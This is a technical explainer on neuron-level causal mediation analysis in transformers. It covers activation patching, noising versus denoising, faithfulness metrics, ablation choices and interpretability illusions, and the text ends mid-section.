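# Neuron-level mediation analysis in transformers: selecting neurons, patching them and checking the selection

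## What neuron-level mediation analysis measures

Neuron-level mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on a neural network's output passes through a chosen set of neurons. Researchers use it mostly on language models. They change a word in a prompt, note how the model's prediction changes, and then work out how much of that change depends on the activity of particular neurons. The method takes its definitions from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians and epidemiologists developed for questions such as how a drug produces its effect. To make the measurements, researchers use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises all of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal parts, around the mediators that each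 study chooses.

### Neurons in a transformer layer

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each token position starts with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and a stack of layers adds further vectors to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions. The attention block brings in information from other positions by forming weighted averages of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adding the result. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for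 each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. A matrix W_in maps the incoming vector x to a longer hidden vector, a nonlinear function g acts on each coordinate of that vector, and a second matrix W_out, the down-projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K

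Here n₁ to n_K are the coordinates of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity, and w₁ to w_K are the rows of W_out. Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Neurons are convenient to experiment on because each one adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the sum on the right. Lowering an activation from 2 to 0 therefore subtracts exactly twice that vector from the residual stream at that position, and all later layers compute from the altered stream. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which the hidden vector is a product of two projections. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, therefore defines a neuron as one coordinate of the input to the down-projection, which applies to both gated and ungated MLPs.

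### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis needs a treatment, an outcome and a mediator between them. The standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. A drug (the treatment) acts on a disease (the outcome) but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin (the mediator), which may also affect the disease. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the patients' improvement comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

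Write x for the reference condition, no drug, and x′ for the changed condition, the drug. Y(x) is the outcome under x, and Z(x) is the amount of aspirin that the patient takes under x. Y(x, Z(x′)) is the outcome for a patient who gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led her to take. Pearl's three effects, which he averages over a population, are then:

Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

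Natural direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x)

Natural indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x)

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when only the mediator changes. "Natural" means that each patient's aspirin dose is the one that patient would take, rather than one the experimenter sets for everyone.

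The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not always in other systems. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if she gets the drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for her. She recovers with the drug, so the total effect is 1. If she gets the drug but her aspirin stays at zero, she remains ill, so the direct effect is 0. She also remains ill if she takes aspirin without the drug, so the indirect effect is 0. The total effect always equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For this patient, the reverse change withdraws the drug but keeps the aspirin. She no longer recovers, so its direct effect is −1, and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

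Y(x, Z(x′)) is very hard to measure in patients because it requires the same person to be both treated and untreated. A doctor has to treat a woman to learn how much aspirin she would take under treatment, and after that she cannot serve as an untreated patient. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that the experiment would require testing the same people twice, with and without the drug. Statisticians get around this by assuming that certain variables are independent of each other.

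Such assumptions are unnecessary for a trained network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that an experimenter can get the model's output on the same sentence under any intervention. Earlier runs don't affect later ones, and the experimenter can read and replace every internal value.

### Computing the effects by activation patching

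Measuring all three effects takes four forward passes, each a single computation from prompt to output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". She runs the source prompt and saves its activations. She then runs the base prompt, but overwrites the chosen activations with the saved ones and lets the rest of the computation proceed. She compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unpatched base run. (Heimersheim and Nanda call the base prompt the "destination"; *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, calls it the "target".) This takes three passes: one for the source, one for the base, and one for the base with the patch. A fourth pass, which patches base activations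 into the source prompt's run, supplies the direct effect.

Vig and colleagues brought this analysis to language models by studying gender bias in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Their prompt is "The nurse said that", and their outcome measure is the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", and the mediator is a neuron at the position of the replaced word. They use "neuron" in a wider sense than the one above, counting each coordinate of a layer's representation, and of the embedding, as a neuron.

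| Run | Prompt | Value of the neuron | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The nurse said that | its own | Y(x) |
| Changed | The man said that | its own | Y(x′) |
| Patched, for the indirect effect | The nurse said that | from the "man" run | Y(x, Z(x′)) |
| Patched, for the direct effect | The man said that | from the "nurse" run | Y(x′, Z(x)) |

In the reference run, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of roughly 0.14. In the changed run, the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of roughly 13.1. Because the ratio varies greatly from sentence to sentence, Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the reference value, which Pearl's definitions allow. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

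The indirect effect of one neuron comes from the third row of the table. The model still processes "The nurse said that", but this one neuron's activation at the word "nurse" is replaced with its value at "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure), the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. The ratio would have doubled, though the effect would be small compared with the total effect of 92.6.

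The same example can be expressed as a logit difference, the outcome measure that most later studies use. Under the softmax function, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The logit for "he" minus the logit for "she" therefore moves from about −1.98 to about 2.57, a total effect of 4.55. The effects of 92.6 and 4.55 describe the same two forward passes, so an effect size is hard to interpret without knowing the outcome measure.

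A result from a single prompt can be a fluke, so Vig and colleagues averaged over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They found a mean total effect of 112.28 in the small version of GPT-2. The same architecture with random weights gave 0.12, so the effect comes from training. They then looked for the neurons that carry the effect and found that patching about 4% of the neurons together matched the whole effect.

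### Noising and denoising

Most patching studies have a behaviour that they want to explain, and this gives the two prompts unequal roles. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy that changes or removes it. Patching can then run in either direction. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run and checks what breaks; denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run and checks what recovers. With Y as the outcome measure and Z as the chosen neurons:

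Noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, Z(corrupted))

Denoising effect = Y(corrupted, Z(clean)) − Y(corrupted)

With these signs, both effects are positive when the neurons support the behaviour, and both are on the scale of the total effect, Y(clean) − Y(corrupted). One might expect them to agree. Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates why they often do not. Suppose that a neuron Z and some other component B both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and that the output depends on them in one of these ways:

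| Output | Noising Z | Denoising Z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if Z and B are both 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 if either Z or B is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (Z + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a behaviour needs both components, corrupting one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising (corrupting activations) as a test of whether the activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising (restoring them) as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it.

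In their imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising picks out only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it, so restoring it restores the behaviour even though the head remains corrupted. A neuron can therefore have a large denoising effect even if the computation happens earlier and the neuron only passes on the result.

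The last column of the table is the interaction, the part of the effect that depends on the state of the other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect is always the denoising effect plus this term:

Interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, Z(clean)) − Y(clean, Z(corrupted)) + Y(corrupted)

The total effect is then the sum of the denoising effect, the direct effect Y(clean, Z(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted), and the interaction. The interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around any patched component, and later nonlinear steps mix the patched and unpatched contributions. The denoising and noising effects can therefore differ greatly. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small helps the model finish sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave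 a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 for this head and a noising effect of only 0.294. A study that ran only one direction would rank the head either first or twelfth among all 144, depending on the direction.

### One name for several quantities

Researchers use the same names for different runs, which makes the literature harder to follow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, add noise to the subject of a factual sentence, restore a clean internal state, and call the recovered probability the indirect effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the same term for the effect of putting a value from the other prompt into the clean run. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026)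 defines the natural indirect effect in the same direction as Marks and colleagues.

| Work | Term | Base run | Values copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect | original sentence ("nurse") | from the changed sentence ("man") |
| Meng and colleagues | indirect effect | corrupted | clean |
| Marks and colleagues | indirect effect | clean | from the other prompt |
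| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | natural indirect effect | clean | corrupted |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | corrupted | clean |

Part of the confusion comes from terminology that predates language models. Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Pearl kept their definition but changed "pure" to "natural". Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls Pearl's indirect effect "pure" and uses "natural" for its counterpart with the treatment switched on. The rest of the disagreement is about which prompt counts as the reference. Pearl's formula leaves the treatment at its reference value, so it describes noising if the clean prompt is the reference and denoising if the corrupted prompt is. Signs also vary. Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched value from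 the unpatched one in their equation but do the opposite in the accompanying figure.

From here on, "indirect effect" means the change in the outcome measure when only the chosen neurons take their values from the other prompt. We state each time whether the effect is from noising or denoising, and we use the signs given above.

### Faithfulness and completeness

An indirect effect measures what a set of neurons does when it alone changes. Someone who proposes the set as an explanation of the behaviour also has to show that the rest of the model matters little. Hence a different intervention: ablate everything outside the set and see how much of the behaviour remains. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a dataset. Let C be the selected set, M the full model, M∖C everything in the model outside C, and ∅ the empty set. Write m(C) for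 the average outcome measure when only C keeps its normal activations. Then:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies both formulas to MLP neurons. The ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is awkward because a low score is good. It indicates that little of the behaviour remains once the selected neurons are removed.

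In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0. The difference is 0.5 with every candidate neuron ablated, 3.65 with only the selected set intact, and 1.2 with only the selected set ablated. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Both calculations subtract m(∅), which is 0.5 here, because a fully ablated model may still favour one answer, and the selected set should get no credit for that. Marks and colleagues describe this remainder as the performance of a model that has information about the task but none about the particular input.

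Both scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports neuron circuits with a faithfulness above 1, which happens when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, so ablating them strengthens it. Not all studies use these formulas. *Sparse Transformer* defines completeness as the share of the target word's probability that survives ablation of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define faithfulness as the difference from the full model, so 0 is ideal. The criteria go back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by Wang and colleagues, which uses a much stricter version of completeness. According to *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), that version removes every subset of the circuit in turn from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the two each time. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark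 for methods of this kind, describes definitions of faithfulness as often ad hoc.

Different sets of neurons can all get a perfect faithfulness score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the model exactly. A completeness test shows that each single-node set is incomplete, because removing that node doesn't change the output. But in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, nobody can inspect the connections to see what a set has left out.

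Yavuz raises the same problem about a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". It answers "Simba" when a particular group of 18 neurons is removed, but removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. This comparison shows that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but not that they were the right set to select. Removing four of them, or four others, might have worked as well.

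## Choosing the neurons, prompts, replacement values and outcome measure

A neuron patching experiment requires four choices: which activations count as neurons, which two prompts to compare, what value to replace a neuron's own with, and what to measure in the output. Each choice can change which neurons the experiment selects.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Researchers have used "neuron" to mean an MLP block's hidden activations, its outputs, or the coordinates of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each token position has 3,072 hidden activations per layer, but 768 MLP outputs and 768 residual coordinates. Vig and colleagues use the term in a wider sense, so 4% of their neurons is a different quantity from 4% of the hidden activations.

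The nonlinearity gives hidden activations an advantage. The function g acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, a layer of two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged, maps the input (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the layer's neurons for a rotated set therefore changes what the model computes. Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

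The residual stream has no privileged axes. If every matrix that writes to it were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it undid the rotation, the model's outputs would stay the same, provided the normalisation layers were adjusted to match. But every coordinate would hold a different number, and a list of the ten most important coordinates would change. MLP outputs have the same weakness, since each one is a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons in the layer. Hidden activations have also worked better than MLP outputs in experiments on ranking neurons.

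A bad choice of coordinates can spread an effect thinly over all of them. If a feature lies along a residual direction with equal weight on all 768 coordinates, each coordinate carries about 1/768 of the effect and no small set stands out. The same can happen with hidden activations, because a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron corresponds to a single feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to evidence that language models represent many features as directions across several neurons. But finding such a direction usually requires training it, and a trained direction can have effects that the model never uses, as the last part of this section explains.

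### Layer and token position

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so the experimenter also has to choose which positions to patch. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to finer patches where the coarse ones have an effect.

A patch at one position can miss part of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used pairs of film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the residual state at either word alone in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still came from the base prompt. Patching the residual stream at every position of a layer is a good test of the code, because no information gets around the patch and the result must equal the total effect exactly. Patching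 only some positions can produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, patching just the adjective and the verb gave about 120% of it at two layers.

Patching several layers at once makes it less certain which layer is responsible for an effect. When Meng and colleagues looked for the layers involved in recalling facts, they restored a window of adjacent MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that of the sum. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak. A strong result for a window is therefore evidence about the window as a whole, but only weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

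### Prompt pairs

Patching can only detect neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that represent the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that determine which fact about the landmark to recall. A neuron that raises the logits of all place names will be about equally active for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching it changes almost nothing. The experiment will miss this neuron even if the model's output depends on it.

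The task of completing the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk has been a test case for prompt design. The names in the clean prompt are John, Mary and John, and the right answer is Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions, each of which traces something different:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | one name | where the model represents the name |
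| John, Mary, Mary | the answer and its place in the sentence | the identity and position of the answer |
| Mary, John, Mary | the answer, but not its place | the identity of the answer alone |
| John, Mary, Alice | no name occurs twice | whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | everything about the names | all components that the task needs |

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified three "name mover" attention heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda patched every head on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three heads. When they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every version of the method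 found all three. Researchers who used only the first kind of prompt would have missed most of the heads that copy the answer, and could not have detected this from their own results.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts with narrow differences for exploring, because these show what each component tracks, and prompts with wide differences for confirming that a proposed set of components is complete. Good pairs are not always available, because the two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, with the words in matching positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that researchers have mostly studied toy tasks where such pairs are easy to write, and that more general behaviours may have no suitable pairs. It is easy to check whether the total effect is close to zero. If it is, the two prompts barely differ in the behaviour under study, and any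 percentage of that effect will be unstable.

### Replacement values

An experimenter who has no matching prompt, or who wants to remove a neuron's contribution altogether, needs another value to put in its place. The common options are:

| Method | Value written into the neuron |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | its average over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | its activation on another input, drawn at random |
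| Optimal ablation | the constant that keeps the output closest to the full model's |
| Patching | its activation on a matched source prompt |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or has to process a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. An estimate of a neuron's contribution should measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

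Zero ablation does badly by this standard. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron, but if a neuron's activation is always close to 5, later layers never receive a zero from it. Zeroing such a neuron can change the output a lot even if resampling it has almost no effect. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a whole attention head or MLP block, even an irrelevant one, can disturb relevant components in later layers, so a circuit has to keep more components to perform well. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but the mean may also be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling always inserts a real activation, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt.

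Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's, averaged over the task. Li and Janson find it by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Any extra loss from zeroing or resampling must therefore come from spoofing.

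The extra loss was large. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may differ for single neurons. The ablation method also affects how good a circuit appears to be. For circuits of 1,000 connections, ablating everything else with optimal constants gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type of ablation was used. Optimal constants may themselves make a circuit look more complete than it is, because a constant can carry information about the task, for example by favouring names in general, even though it carries none about the individual prompt.

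Mediation analysis deliberately introduces the false information from the other prompt to measure its effect, so it needs patched values. Ablation can still serve as a rough substitute. When Li and Janson ranked the components by each ablation method, the rank correlation with the patching results was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

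Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, which avoids having to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated their experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared noise with token replacement, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly visible under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement.

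The name task suggests an explanation. On clean prompts, the name mover heads direct 58% of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement swaps the roles of the two names but keeps this pattern, whereas noise splits the attention between them, at 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that guide the name movers, they recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where the clean run is 1) but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently damaged the mechanism as well as hiding the name. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only where no suitable replacement tokens exist. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

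### Outcome measures

The outcome measure can change how neurons rank. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers on each of two prompts. Neuron A affects only the first prompt, where the model is undecided, and neuron B affects only the second, where the model is already confident. Each raises the logit difference by 1, so they tie on that measure. Neuron A ranks higher if the measure is the change in the answer's probability, because the same logit change shifts the probability more when the model is undecided.

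| Measure for the correct answer | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 to 1 (+1) | 4 to 5 (+1) |
| Probability | 0.500 to 0.731 (+0.231) | 0.982 to 0.993 (+0.011) |
| Probability ratio | 1.0 to 2.7 (+1.7) | 54.6 to 148.4 (+93.8) |

A matters about 20 times as much as B when measured by probability, but the probability ratio makes B matter more than 50 times as much as A. Their effects on the logit difference are equal, which matches what happens inside the network, where each adds the same amount to the same output. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

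Dividing by the reference value, as Vig and colleagues do, reduces the problem because both neurons then score 1.7. But the scale is still exponential, so a few prompts can dominate an average. A neuron that raises the logit difference by 4 on a single prompt scores 53.6 on that prompt, about the same as the total for a neuron that raises it by 1 on each of 31 prompts.

Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, because their threshold for a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. When they replaced all three names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected, although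 the logit difference still revealed both.

The choice of measure can change which token appears to have the larger effect. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of MLP layers at the subject's last token with their effect at its middle tokens. Under Gaussian noise, the effect at the last token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used Gaussian noise and probability when they concluded that models recall facts at the last subject token.

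These considerations mostly favour the logit difference. It also cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers equally, such as a neuron that favours any name. Its main weakness is in denoising, where the corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that breaks the model will then pull the two logits together, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several measures, since this takes almost no extra computation once the runs are done. Accuracy is the least useful measure for finding neurons, because it misses every contribution that doesn't change the top answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full output distributions, so it suits questions about the model's output as a whole.

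### Patches that create an effect

Even with sensible choices, a patch can change the output through a route that the intact model never uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this for patches along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_source and p_base are the projections of the two activation vectors onto it, the patch is:

patched activation = base activation + (p_source − p_base) v

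Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and returns the third plus twice the second, so the output always equals x. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so they call it causally disconnected. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Neuron 3 carries x to the output.

The problem arises in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, for example when we patch along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1. The source activations are (5, 0, 5) and the base activations are (1, 0, 1), so their projections onto the diagonal differ by 2.83. Adding 2.83 times the diagonal to the base activations raises neurons 1 and 2 by 2 each.

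| Patch from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the diagonal of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| neurons 1 and 2, both whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works as well as patching neuron 3, although neither of the neurons it changes passes on any signal when the network runs normally. It works because the disconnected neuron's activation differs between the inputs, and patching along the diagonal direction transfers that difference to the dormant neuron.

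Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. On the name task, patching along a trained direction in the hidden activations of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Patching all the hidden activations in that layer, which include everything along the direction, raised the difference by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the down-projection maps to zero and a remainder. Patching the first part alone had no effect, but patching only the remainder removed just 13.5% of the difference. MLP blocks have plenty of room for such directions because the down-projection reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768 and so ignores at least 2,304. A trained direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test.

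In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that the next layer ignores, so even a good explanation will include some of this variation. They applied the splitting test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching along the connected part of its direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct neuron.

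This result depends on scaling. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to that length, the patch gives the full 5. But the misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The 46.7% drop in logit difference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They reproduced this figure and took it as a failure to find anything in the MLP, since a direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that many components contribute to such a circuit, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a further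 experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. On the name task, Makelov and colleagues tested with new names and sentence templates.

None of these objections explains how one direction can have a larger effect than the full set of activations that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz later proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in this way on the final residual state had 3.0 times the total effect of changing the prompt. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed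 most of the excess by training towards the total effect instead of the largest possible one. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective, which supports Makelov and colleagues' warning even if one objects to the word "illusion".

### How far the problem reaches for whole neurons

The toy network's version of the problem doesn't arise when patching sets of whole neurons. In the last row of the table above, patching neurons 1 and 2 copies the actual source value of each, and the dormant neuron's source value is 0. Patching whole neurons can't change a neuron's activation if it is the same in both runs, and a neuron without output weights can't pass its change to another neuron.

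Cancellation between neurons can still mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, construct a layer with four neurons and this output:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

Neurons 1 and 2 are always equal, so they cancel, and only neurons 3 and 4 determine the output. Let the base activations be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source activations (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only neuron 2's source value into the base activations gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. By this measure, neuron 2 accounts for the total effect, although it never influences the output of the intact network. Patching neurons 1 and 2 together leaves y at 1, which reveals the mistake.

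Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models, except where the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. Partial cancellation is much easier to produce. A change in the hidden activations may lie mostly in directions that the down-projection maps to zero. The contributions of the individual neurons are then large but nearly add up to zero, while those of a subset may not. For example, if four neurons change the logit difference by +3, +2, −1 and −3, the whole layer has an effect of about 1, but someone who selects the two neurons with the largest positive effects will measure about 5.

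These two neurons push the output towards the answer when the source prompt runs normally, so the 5 measures a real effect. But the layer doesn't send that much information forward, because the other two neurons cancel most of it. Choosing neurons by effect size favours this outcome for the same reason that training a direction does. A simple safeguard is to also patch all the hidden neurons at the same layer and position, and to report that effect next to the selected set's.

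### Activations outside the model's normal range

Patching whole neurons can also produce combinations of activations that no prompt produces. Grant and colleagues prove this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0). If the source is at (r, 0) and the base is at (0, r), copying the first neuron from the source gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. Every possible patch stays inside the natural range only if each value of a neuron can occur together with every combination of values of the others. The convex regions that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the neuron axes. Real activations are correlated, so with enough pairs of prompts some patches will fall outside the natural range.

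Much of this may do no harm. A change that the next weight matrix maps to zero has no effect on anything later, and the down-projection removes most dimensions of the hidden vector in this way. Other changes activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example has two classes of input, A and B, and a layer of three ReLU units whose sum decides the class. The third unit is 0 on every natural input. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the two classes, a common way to steer a model. The answer changes to A, but in one of the two cases the first two units stay at 0 and the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit. The experiment then appears to confirm how the network recognises class A, even though no natural member of class A activates that unit.

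A pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the same patch gives the answer A when a separate context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, C, which the unpatched network gives only once the value passes 1. Tests using only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far interventions push activations from their natural distribution in Llama language models. They tested adding mean differences, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses them as a few active features), and a version of DAS. All three moved the activations further than natural variation would. They did not measure patches on single neurons, so the evidence for those is the proof above.

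Their remedy is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. For each patch, they collect real inputs that already have the property the patch is supposed to create, and average their activations to get a target. They then add a penalty to the training of DAS, where ĥ is the patched activation vector, t is the target and ε sets the weight of the penalty:

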